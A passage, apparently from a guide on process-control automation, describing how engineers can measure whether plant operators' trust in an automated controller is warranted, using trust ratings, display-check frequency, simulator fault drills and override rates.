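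| Simulator drills with unannounced faults | Whether operators notice a fault and can take over | How attentive they are on an ordinary shift |

The ratings can come from as few as two questions, one about the controller and one about the operator's own manual control. Engineers should ask about particular situations, such as a change of feed, because an operator may trust the controller during steady running but not during start-up.

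Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so the frequency of display checks can help to judge trust. Operators normally check less often after a new controller settles in, but if they almost stop checking, they may have become complacent.

Drills are necessary because real hazards are too rare to measure how reliably operators detect them. If operators caught all four hazards that occurred in 100 shifts, their long-run detection rate could still be as low as 40%. If they caught 18 of 20 simulated faults, the estimated range would be about 68% to 99%, at least under drill conditions.

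Suppose the override rate halves over six months. If trust ratings have risen, replays of past upsets show that the controller now handles more of them, and operators still catch 18 of 20 faults in drills, their greater trust is probably warranted. If trust ratings have risen but the controller has not improved and operators now catch only 11 of 20, complacency is more likely. If trust ratings have not risen and clamps have become more common, operators are probably using clamps to restrict the controller instead of overriding it.

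Operators should be able to give their ratings anonymously, and managers should not set a target for the ratings. Otherwise, operators may learn to report trust just as they learned to leave a clamped controller on.
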